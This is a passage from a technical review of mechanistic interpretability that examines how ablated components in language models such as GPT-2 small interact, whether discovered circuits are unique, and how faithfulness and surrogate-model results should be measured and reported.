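| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.596 | +0.24 | no |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are present. L10H2, which attends equally to both names, is much closer to a true backup. L11H2 has the largest interaction, but it is harmful in the intact model and becomes useful only after the name movers are removed. These two heads account for 0.86 of the column's total of 1.06, so the claim that the backups compensate for the name movers mostly describes two of the eight heads.

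The total of 1.06 matches Erramilli's group interaction on one template. This is probably a coincidence, because the replacement values and prompts differ and the column leaves out the 1,729 sets that contain two or more backups.

The primary-negative interaction may be just as concentrated. The negative name mover L10H7 alone has an interaction of about 1.52 with the primary group. This head hurts the intact model's performance but helps once the name movers are removed.

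### Choosing a group by the effect under test

Wang and colleagues picked the eight backups because their direct effect on the logit difference passed a threshold after the name movers were knocked out. This rule didn't measure how much a head's effect had grown, so a head that always contributes a little could qualify. That would explain why L10H10 and L10H1 are on the list.

The rule also tends to select heads with a positive interaction, so citing the group's interaction as evidence that backups exist is circular. Sorting the heads by how they attend gives a very different result: the interactions of the four name-mover-like heads total 0.11, and those of the other four total 0.95.

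Selecting heads and measuring their interactions on the same prompts adds a second bias. Even if none of the 141 other heads interacted with the name movers, noise with a standard error of 0.05 per head would make the eight largest measured interactions total about 0.8. Most of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' standard errors are closer to 0.005, which would give a total of only about 0.08. Using separate prompts for selection and measurement removes this bias but not the circularity.

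Gong and colleagues tested whether knocking out any three heads would make the same eight backup heads look important. They ranked heads by how much their effect on the output grew after the name movers were removed. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets instead of the name movers lowered the figure to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups' response is therefore specific to the name movers, although the list of eight still comes from a similar knockout.

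### Other ways to form groups

Grouping by layer needs no prior knowledge of the model. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) treats blocks of two adjacent layers as units and measures four language models with every subset of up to six units removed (up to four in the largest model). Excluding a few critical units, whose removal alone breaks the model, pairs had positive interactions that were strongest between neighbours and close to zero beyond about ten layers. When three units were removed, pair terms explained 52% to 76% of the departure from additivity.

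If neighbouring layers interact most, merging them hides some of the strongest interactions inside a unit. Su and colleagues repeated the measurement with single layers in one model, for up to three removals, and found the same structure, so the merging didn't create it.

A pairwise model can fail badly on their critical units. After one critical unit is removed, removing another can't do much further damage, so their pair interactions are large and negative. Sets chosen using a model with only single and pair terms therefore included several critical units, and were 189 to 226,000 times worse than the best sets.

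The choice of replacement also affects which layers belong together. Su and colleagues replaced each run of removed layers with a linear map fitted to approximate the whole run. In Llama-3.1-8B, at the largest number of removals, this cut the share of the loss due to interactions from 57% to 28%. The best layers to remove were scattered in separate runs without the map, but with it they formed a single block, or a block plus one other run.

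Even a single layer may be too coarse. In the model studied in *Accordion* (2026), layer 8 writes to the residual stream twice. Removing only its mixture-of-experts output (a variant of the MLP block) worsened predictions by 10.23 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing both outputs worsened them by 9.07. An experiment that treats the layer as one unit gives only the second number. In GPT-2 small, layer 10 contains one name mover, four of the backups and one negative name mover, so grouping by layer would mix all three of Erramilli's groups.

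Components can also be grouped by token position. Erramilli divided a small transformer, trained on artificial sequences, into 32 units, one per layer and position. Four units carried 98.4% of the squared effect, and 12 masks were enough to predict the response to new masks with an R² of 0.935. Such units make sense when each position plays the same role in every prompt. In IOI prompts with different wordings, the fifth token might be a name in one prompt and a verb in another.

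Clustering groups components by their connections within the model. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, build a graph of learned features, weight each link by a gradient times an activation, and merge strongly linked features into supernodes. Their search starts with the supernodes and then refines the promising ones. Because the weights are first-order estimates, a dormant backup feature may end up in the wrong cluster. Uddin and colleagues also warn of circularity in using the same ablations to discover and validate a circuit.

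*K-MSHC* (2025) also goes from coarse to fine, but uses ablation from the start. It slides a window across adjacent layers, ablates all heads inside it, and scores each layer by the smallest performance drop among the windows that cover it. It then searches for individual heads only in the layers with the highest scores.

Any search of this kind can discard a group whose members' effects cancel. In Erramilli's measurements, mean-ablating the primary and negative heads together changes the logit difference by only 0.136, while ablating the negative heads alone changes it by 2.270. A search that began with these five heads as one unit would probably drop all of them. Redundancy causes a similar failure when a component and its backup are in different groups.

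*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes whole blocks, heads and neurons in a single optimisation, rather than using one unit size. It produces a circuit but does not measure how the circuit's parts interact.

### The order of an interaction depends on the units

Merging components into groups can hide interactions but can't raise their order. An interaction among m groups is the sum of the interactions among sets of components drawn from those groups, with at least one member from each. So if no set of more than k components interacts, no set of more than k groups does either. The reverse doesn't hold, because groups whose effects add perfectly may still contain many interactions among their own components.

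Switching to units at a different stage of the computation can change the order too. Erramilli showed this with compiled Tracr programs, using their variables as units. Two of the programs detect the letter A followed by the letter B. Let a be 1 if the previous token is A, b be 1 if the current token is B, and d be the finished detector, so that

d = a × b

If d is one of the units, the output depends on that unit alone and an additive model is exact. If only a and b are available, the same computation is an AND, which needs a pair term. Erramilli compared the two descriptions on all 243 possible inputs. The additive model had a held-out R² of 1.0 when d was among the units, but explained about half of the detector's variance when it had only the token variables. With pair products added, the fitted model selected only a × b and R² returned to 1.0.

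The variance formulas from the section on Sobol indices predict the figure of one half. If three letters are equally likely, d has variance 1/9 × 8/9 = 8/81. The single effects of a and b have variance 2/81 each, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 4/81, which is half the total.

To check that the output uses the detector, Erramilli erased it from the final residual stream, which lowered the output's R² from 1.00 to about −0.05 in one program and −0.51 in the other. Writing back a reconstruction from a and b without the product raised R² to only about 0.55, while including the product restored it to 1.00.

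Trained models have no compiler to label their variables, so researchers must choose the units themselves, and that choice can determine whether they find an interaction. If two attention heads show a strong AND interaction, a later neuron may already represent their conjunction. A researcher who chose that neuron as the unit would record a single effect rather than an interaction.

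## Checking whether a circuit found by intervention is the only one

Once the researcher has chosen the units, a circuit search finds a set of components that passes some test. Other sets may pass the same test, so the researcher needs to check whether the circuit is the only one. Papers often refer to "the" circuit for a task as if only one set could pass.

A circuit is identifiable under a list of criteria if exactly one circuit meets all of them. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. The criteria have to specify the prompts, the score, the type of ablation and any limit on size, because changing one of these can change which circuits qualify.

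Non-identifiability differs from the variation between prompt samples covered earlier, which shrinks as the samples grow. If two circuits both meet the criteria on every prompt of the kind under study, no amount of data can distinguish them. Running both circuits on the same large set of new prompts is one way to tell the two problems apart. If both pass, sampling error is unlikely to explain why the circuits differ.

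### Redundancy gives several smallest circuits

In the two-component OR model, either component alone reproduces the output, so there are two sufficient circuits. They are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't decide between them, even though we know the response to all four masks exactly. The AND model has only one sufficient circuit, which contains both components.

The number of smallest circuits multiplies with each step that more than one component can carry out. If a behaviour takes four steps, and any one of a separate set of three components can carry out each step, those 12 components form 3⁴ = 81 smallest circuits.

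Several circuits can also qualify when the components don't interact. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the score, and a circuit qualifies if it scores at least 6. Any six components are enough, so there are 210 smallest circuits. Finding two circuits for a task is therefore not evidence that their components back each other up.

The responses to the interventions still determine a unique complete list of sufficient circuits. The ambiguity arises when a researcher reports one circuit from that list as the explanation.

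### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed the circuits that reproduce a network's behavior in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two inputs. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly.

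They then looked for interpretations, which assign a logic gate to each neuron. A neuron can fit more than one gate. For example, if its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1, a cut-off of 0.3 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 0.7 makes it an AND gate.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. To test a match, they copied an intermediate value from the algorithm's run on one input into its run on another, did the same with the matching neurons in the network, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output.

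| Part of the explanation | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Computes XOR on its own | 85 |
| Gates for the neurons in a circuit | Gate values fit the activations | 535.8 per circuit, on average |
| Neurons that hold an algorithm's values | Outputs agree after every swap | 159 for the two algorithms |

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. The 85 circuits include some with unnecessary parts, because the search kept every circuit that worked. Many interpretations also differ only trivially. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Some differ only in a gate's output for combinations of values it never receives. Only six of the 24 differ in the value they give any neuron on the four possible inputs, though that still leaves more than one interpretation.

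Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off at four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

### Two nearly disjoint circuits for one task

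Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but two examples are enough to disprove uniqueness. Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for them in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep while zero-ablating the rest, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. On the IOI task, this gave two circuits:

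| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

The last row of the table rules out simple redundancy. If A and B were like the two components of the OR model, B could perform the task after A was removed. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to roughly chance. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or some of the 30,000 edges outside both circuits disrupt B. Knowing that a circuit is sufficient therefore isn't enough to predict how the model will behave when another circuit is removed.

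The 4.1% overlap is low largely because the search penalized overlap. When Chen and colleagues left out the penalty and changed only the random starting point, two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%. Penalizing overlap is a fair way to prove that different circuits exist, but it doesn't show how much two circuits typically differ. The circuits also overlap more in their nodes, such as heads and MLPs, than in their edges, with a node overlap of 64.2%. Chance could account for most of that, because each circuit contains about 70% of all nodes, and random selections of that size would overlap by 54%.

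Zero ablation probably also allows more alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, with the heads in each layer in different orders. When they replaced pruned edges with values from corrupted prompts, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any run appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, 302 of 6,951 did. The zero-ablated circuits were about six times larger, which could explain some of the difference. But zero ablation also removes the average outputs that later layers rely on. A circuit then needs edges that restore normal operating conditions as well as edges that carry the names, and many different edges may be able to restore those conditions.

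### Three edges and no indispensable one

If a model has many circuits for a task, they might still all need the same core. All 20 IOI circuits found with the overlap penalty shared 11 edges, whereas random circuits of that size would share none. Chen and colleagues report that a circuit of only these 11 edges still had an accuracy above 90%. Within it, they found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output.

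L10H7 is a negative name mover, so it writes against the names it attends to. On its own, it probably works by counting how often each name occurs. Zero ablation removes the query and key inputs that would direct its attention, so it should attend equally to all earlier tokens and suppress the repeated name more than the name that occurs once. If so, the circuit solves most of the task in a way that the full model doesn't, so sufficiency alone is weak evidence about mechanism.

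Chen and colleagues then removed these edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. This is true of the full model but not of the three-edge circuit on its own, where the edges form a chain, so cutting any one disconnects the output from the input. Each pair of edges has an interaction of about +68 percentage points. It is unclear why a second cut to the same chain does so much damage, and the paper doesn't offer a mechanism.

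The evidence that the model can perform the task without any of the three edges is weaker. When Chen and colleagues barred these edges from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the full task. The search succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. This split makes the task easier, because within each order the right answer is always the first name mentioned or always the second. A circuit could then succeed by position alone, without detecting which name is repeated.

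### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also argue that we should expect different circuits to do the same job. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, edges that add 1 and 4 have the same total effect as edges that add 2 and 3, although the two pairs share no edges. GPT-2 small has about 2^7,200 possible circuits of 1,158 edges. If there are fewer distinguishable outputs than circuits, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output, and if there are far fewer, some circuits with nearly the same output must also share few edges.

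The argument needs two assumptions to reach a conclusion about accuracy:

- Local linearity: the effects of keeping different edges add up, apart from a small error.
- Margin: on every prompt, the top logit leads the next by at least γ, and pruning changes no logit by as much as γ/2. The top answer then stays on top.

The effects of a few heads often fail to add, so linearity is doubtful when a circuit leaves out 96% of the edges. The counting step shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model comes from the margin assumption, which already requires the pruned circuits' logits to stay close to the full model's.

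The number of possible results also grows with the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 200 distinguishable logit differences on each, there are about 2^7,600 possible results. This exceeds the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. The argument makes non-uniqueness plausible when the test is short or lenient, but the circuits that Chen and colleagues found are better evidence.

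### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often show that changing a group of neurons changes a model's answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how much of such a group is necessary, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected MLP neurons with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer "flips" if the model then prefers Simba to Scar.

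Yavuz could run all 4,096 subsets because there were only 12 neurons. The table counts the questions on which two disjoint subsets each flipped the answer.

| Model | Questions the full group flips | With disjoint flipping subsets | Pairs with a clear interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 726 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 726 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 11 of 660 |

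Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The disjoint subsets Yavuz identified are not circuits in Chen and colleagues' sense, because they are enough to change the answer but not to produce it. Yavuz also identified them from the two logits, without checking what text the model then generated.

The last two columns fit the earlier example of ten additive components. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for Scar by 1. If the preference starts at 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, and many sets of three are disjoint. If it starts at 6.5, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 share at least two members. Yavuz found this pattern across the three models: disjoint subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a starting preference below 4, and for 4 of 13 questions with a starting preference above 4. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after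 seeing some of the data.

Interactions may be less rare than the table suggests. A pair's interaction counted only if it exceeded three times the rounding noise, a threshold that reached 1.5 logits in the noisiest model. Subsets also had only about 80% of the sum of their members' individual effects, which suggests many smaller interactions. The selection favoured neurons that matter individually, so it could have missed ones that work only in combination.

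A separate experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying information about the question. Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two cities in questions about capitals, and selected 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing the group cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The 12 neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to rephrasings and new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing. The activations were nearly the same whatever the question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on rather than information about the cities. Circuits found with zero ablation may contain components of this kind.

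### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units matter on different examples of a task. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

The experiments covered six tasks in five models, with 1,000 examples per task. Each example's units were the top 10% by estimated effect, and a task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of its examples. The effect estimates came from EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method described earlier, and from RelP, which replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed back from layer to layer. In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap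 is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed.

| Units and method | Reuse | Specificity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are the reverse. Learned features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

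The 10% cut-off contributes to the first result. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so each example's circuit has 23 units, and the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, so any two selections of 23 MLP blocks share at least 20, whatever the tasks.

The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. On average, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and MLP blocks, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. A circuit from one method therefore can't be taken to represent all valid circuits. The low overlap doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, though, because either method may have estimated the effects badly.

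### What narrows the set

Of the ways to narrow the set of possible circuits, requiring a circuit to match more of the model's output has the most direct support. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from different random starting points. When a circuit only had to favour the right answer, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.064. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 0.34. On a Python documentation completion task, the lowest overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344. Even under the stricter criterion, some pairs of circuits still differed in most of their edges.

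Requiring circuits to be minimal sometimes narrows the choice. The full version of the XOR example from Hadad and colleagues has six components, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which equals x₂. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 give the right output. Five of these contain no smaller working circuit, and only one has a single component. But minimality can't break a tie like the one in the OR model, and Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation in their networks either.

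Another test requires a circuit to work for a whole range of replacement values. Hadad and colleagues applied it to circuits found with zero or mean ablation, and between 37% and 67% failed, depending on the dataset and the type of ablation. They did not count how many different circuits would pass, and there may be many.

Combining different kinds of tests also rules out candidates. Yavuz's capital-city group passed every check except replacing activations with those from similar questions. Applying both of Li and Subramani's requirements may reject too many candidates, since no type of unit they tried did well on both. Méloux and colleagues also recommend using multiple tests, but nobody has measured how many of their 85 XOR circuits would pass a combined set.

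Another approach is to train models that have simpler circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit preserved task performance, while ablating the circuit severely reduced it.

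One circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so very long lists should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model. Other explanations might not predict these mistakes, so the result is better evidence of mechanism than accuracy on the original task.

Gao and colleagues did not test whether their circuits are the only ones. A model with fewer connections has fewer possible alternative circuits, but some redundancy remained, and they merged duplicate parts of the nesting circuit by hand. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, so the method can't yet be used on leading models. Their attempt to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one is preliminary.

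The remaining option is to accept that several explanations are valid. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions from different starting points. Accepting several explanations is reasonable if the goal is to predict the output, since any faithful circuit can do that, but it is riskier if the goal is to disable a behaviour. In the OR model, removing component 1 in the belief that it is the only circuit leaves the behaviour unchanged.

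## Choosing what to report when full measurement is out of reach

Nobody can measure every interaction in a large model or list every circuit that passes a test, so researchers report summaries that take less computation. Each summary supports a particular claim and leaves out some interactions.

| What researchers report | Claim it supports | Interactions it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of single components | Changing this component alone has this effect | All those between specific components |
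| Group knockout | The behaviour depends on something in the group | Which members interact, and how the group interacts with the rest |
| Circuit faithfulness | The circuit reproduces the output when everything else is ablated | It mixes them with single effects |
| Surrogate R² | Predictions are accurate on average for masks like the test masks | Those that the test masks rarely trigger |
| Stability score | New prompts would give a similar circuit | All of them |

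*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, criticizes many papers for showing hand-picked examples, omitting simple baselines and neglecting reproducibility. It recommends reporting several kinds of evidence together, but it lists no measure of interactions.

### Rankings, knockouts and stability scores

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams could submit one importance score per component. The organisers then used the top-scoring components to build nine circuits, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model. This procedure assumes that a component's score stays valid whatever else is in the circuit, which is false in the IOI task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the negative name mover L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model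 but by only 0.62 once the S-inhibition head L8H6 is gone. Averages also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the mean effect.

Group knockouts test components jointly. The five-head knockouts by Bair and colleagues show that a capability depends on a set of heads. But five heads have 26 possible interactions, and one knockout measures only the sum of those interactions and the five single-head effects.

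Knocking out a group of components together can still reveal an interaction that a pair test misses. For example, the backup head L11H2 has an interaction of 0.596 with the three name movers as a group, but only 0.008 ± 0.011 with L9H9, the strongest of the three.

Barez and colleagues measure a knockout's specificity by dividing its effect on the target task by the sum of its effects on the target and control tasks. This ratio depends on the number of control tasks. If a knockout lowers performance by 50 points on the target and 2 points on each control, its specificity is 0.86 with four controls and 0.56 with twenty.

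Stability scores measure whether the search would return the same circuit again. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits from bootstrap resamples across all their models and tasks. They recommend reporting this overlap and the variation in circuit error for at least 100 resamples. A high overlap doesn't make a circuit complete, because a search based on single effects will miss the same dormant backup component every time.

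One team in the competition used bootstrapping to discard edges whose scores changed sign between samples. This probably removes a lot of noise. But an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others may be part of a real interaction, and the filter would discard it too.

### How faithfulness absorbs interactions

Let C be a circuit and R everything outside it. *MIB* defines faithfulness as the share of the total effect that the circuit recovers:

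faithfulness = [f(C) − f(∅)] / [f(N) − f(∅)]

Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead follow Wang and colleagues in using the difference f(N) − f(C), which is the removal effect of R. They calculate the values needed from their split of GPT-2 small into the IOI circuit and the other heads, described in the section on grouping, and average over 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Drop in logit difference |
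|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |
| Interaction between circuit and other heads | −2.52 ± 0.08 |

Ablating every head lowers the score less than ablating the circuit alone. This holds on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts aren't responsible. Once the circuit is ablated, also ablating the other heads raises the score by 1.08.

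Neither version of faithfulness reveals this. The difference version gives 1.44, which is the total of all single effects and interactions among the 118 outside heads. Positive and negative terms can cancel in that total, and it excludes every set that contains a circuit head. The ratio version gives (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68, or 61%. Its numerator combines two quantities:

f(C) − f(∅) = Δ(C) + I(C,R)

Here that is 4.75 − 2.52, or about 2.24 using the unrounded values. Faithfulness would also be 61% in a model where removing the circuit had an effect of only 2.24 and nothing interacted with the circuit.

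The remedy takes very little computation. Four scores determine the interaction:

I(C,R) = f(C) + f(R) − f(N) − f(∅)

Barez and colleagues already recommend measuring sufficiency, f(C)/f(N), and necessity, 1 − f(R)/f(N). If a paper reports both along with the intact score, f(N), it needs only one more measurement to compute the interaction between C and R, which is the score with everything ablated. If that score is zero, the interaction is sufficiency minus necessity, multiplied by the intact score. A single component has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0 in the OR model, and a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1 in the AND model.

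Benchmark scores average faithfulness over many circuit sizes, which loses more detail. *MIB* uses two such averages. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares attribution methods on Llama 3.1 by CMD, averaged over three random seeds.

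*MIB* tests circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges, but its averaging gives those with at most 5% of the edges only about 7% of the weight. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at those small sizes and were perfect at every larger size would have a CMD of about 0.07, close to many published results. Researchers usually try to explain small circuits, so the faithfulness at each size is worth reporting too.

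The rule for selecting a circuit's components also matters. In the competition results, one gradient method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2. The same circuits can't produce both numbers, since an average faithfulness of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. Presumably one set of circuits leaves out components with negative effects and the other keeps them. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that CMD can penalise methods for correctly finding negative components, because including them lowers the circuit's score.

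### When to stop adding terms

A surrogate gives more information than a faithfulness score because it predicts the response to each mask. The researcher then has to decide whether it needs interaction terms. Erramilli proposes a rule:

1. Fit an additive model, using gradients if they are available and masks if they aren't.
2. Test it on held-out masks, at the scale of intervention for which the result is intended.
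3. If the error exceeds the noise floor, try a small correction, such as multiplying all the effects by one constant.
4. Add pair terms only if the error persists and they reduce it reproducibly on held-out masks.

The third step can save a lot of work. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, attribution patching had a held-out R² of 0.818 for large interventions, because it overestimated their effects. Fitting one constant raised this to 0.960, close to the 0.969 from a sparse fit to the masks, and eight masks were enough to estimate the constant fairly well. But a constant cannot account for an effect that appears only when two components change together.

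When defining "reproducibly", it helps to set a minimum effect size as well as a test of consistency. When Erramilli repeated the IOI group analysis with 200 different splits of the masks, the primary-backup term reduced the error in 199 of them, but only by about 2% on average. Whether that justifies including the term depends on what the model will be used for.

Erramilli's study of Qwen-2.5-7B meets the rule's condition for stopping. The components were eight directions in the residual stream, each at a different layer, that separate harmful from harmless prompts. Erramilli shifted the activations along different combinations of these directions and measured how strongly Qwen favoured the opening words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer. Erramilli fitted models to these measurements at intervention scales of 0.5 and 1.0, then tested them at 0.75 on 128 new combinations and 224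 new prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Mean absolute error | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with scale corrections | 20 | 0.003790 | 0.9829 |
| With all 28 pair terms | 48 | 0.003801 | 0.9835 |

The pair terms made the error 0.29% larger, with a 95% interval from 3.56% larger to 5.65% smaller. Erramilli had decided in advance that a 5% improvement would matter, so the study doesn't quite rule out a useful gain. Erramilli calls the result a stopping decision, not proof that the two models are equivalent.

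It is also weak evidence that large models are additive in general. The error and R² together imply that the responses had a standard deviation of only about 0.036. If that is in units of log probability, the interventions barely changed the model's output. Small interventions make most smooth responses look additive, because pair effects shrink with the square of the intervention size while single effects shrink in proportion to it. Ablating whole heads is a much larger intervention.

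### Why a high R² can miss a rare interaction

An interaction of size J that occurs in a fraction q of masks adds about J²q(1 − q) to the variance of the responses. Suppose the additive effects have a standard deviation of 1 across masks, and an interaction of size 2 occurs in one mask in 200. The interaction adds about 0.02 to the variance, so an additive model that misses it still has an R² of 0.98, even though its predictions are off by 2 on the masks where the interaction occurs. A held-out set of 200 random masks has a 37% chance of containing no such mask.

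One of Erramilli's compiled programs for detecting A followed by B shows a milder version of this. The additive reconstruction matched the program's internal detector with an R² of 0.93, mostly because it was right in the common case where the pattern is absent, but it restored the output's R² to only about 0.55.

The test set therefore needs both random masks and masks that ablate suspected partners together. Reporting the largest error, or the error for each number of ablated components, would also reveal failures that can't be seen in the average.

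### A plan for 144 heads and a million runs

Suppose a researcher has 144 heads to study and enough compute for a million runs, where a run is one prompt under one mask. At the speed assumed in the cost table, the runs would take about 50 minutes for GPT-2 small and about two days for 144 heads of a model that requires 65 times as much computation.

| Stage | Masks | Prompts | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
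| Screening: noise and denoise each head | 290 | 300 | 87,000 |
| Screening: ablate each head after a leading group | 284 | 300 | 85,200 |
| Random masks for fitting | 2,000 | 150 | 300,000 |
| Held-out masks | 400 | 300 new | 120,000 |
| Confirmation of 30 candidates | 91 | 2,000 new | 182,000 |
| Confirmation repeated with mean ablation | 91 | 1,000 | 91,000 |
| Random pairs outside the shortlist | 300 | 300 | 90,000 |
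| Reserve for follow-up | – | – | 44,800 |

Screening uses both noising and denoising because either one alone can miss important heads, as happened in the IOI rankings. The researcher groups the top three heads from each ranking, which gives two groups. With each group ablated in turn, the researcher then ablates every other head one at a time. This should find backups such as L11H2 if the group contains the heads they back up.

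The random masks should match the intended use, so for someone who plans to prune about 14 heads, each mask ablates 14. Any given pair is then ablated together in about 18 of the 2,000 masks, which is enough to suggest candidate pairs. Any given triple is ablated together in only one or two, so the fit gives almost no information about triples.

Of the 400 held-out masks, 300 come from the same distribution and 100 ablate suspected partners together. The stopping rule then determines whether the surrogate needs pair terms.

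Confirmation uses new prompts so that selection doesn't inflate the estimates. A candidate can be two heads, or a head and a group. With the per-prompt standard deviation of 1.18 from the section on sampling error, 2,000 prompts give 80% power to detect an interaction of about 0.1 after a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests. The 300 random pairs are a check for interactions the shortlist missed, like the earlier check on pairs with small cross terms.

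Spending the whole budget on all 10,296 pairs would allow only 96 prompts per mask. After correcting for that many tests, the researcher could reliably detect only interactions above about 0.65. Testing every pair is still the better choice for someone who wants to find every very large pair interaction and doesn't care about groups. For GPT-2 small, measuring all pairs precisely costs only about $70, so the staged plan is mainly useful when each run is expensive.

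The write-up should state:

- the type of ablation, the source of the replacement values, and which results held under a second type;
- the mask distribution, including how many components each mask ablates;
- the units of the score, with the four scores for the intact model, the circuit, the rest and the fully ablated model;
- the number of prompts and templates, and which prompts were used for selection and which for confirmation;
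- the number of candidates tested, including those that failed, and the correction applied;
- the alternatives sought, such as other random starts or searches that penalise overlap, and how many of the resulting circuits also passed.
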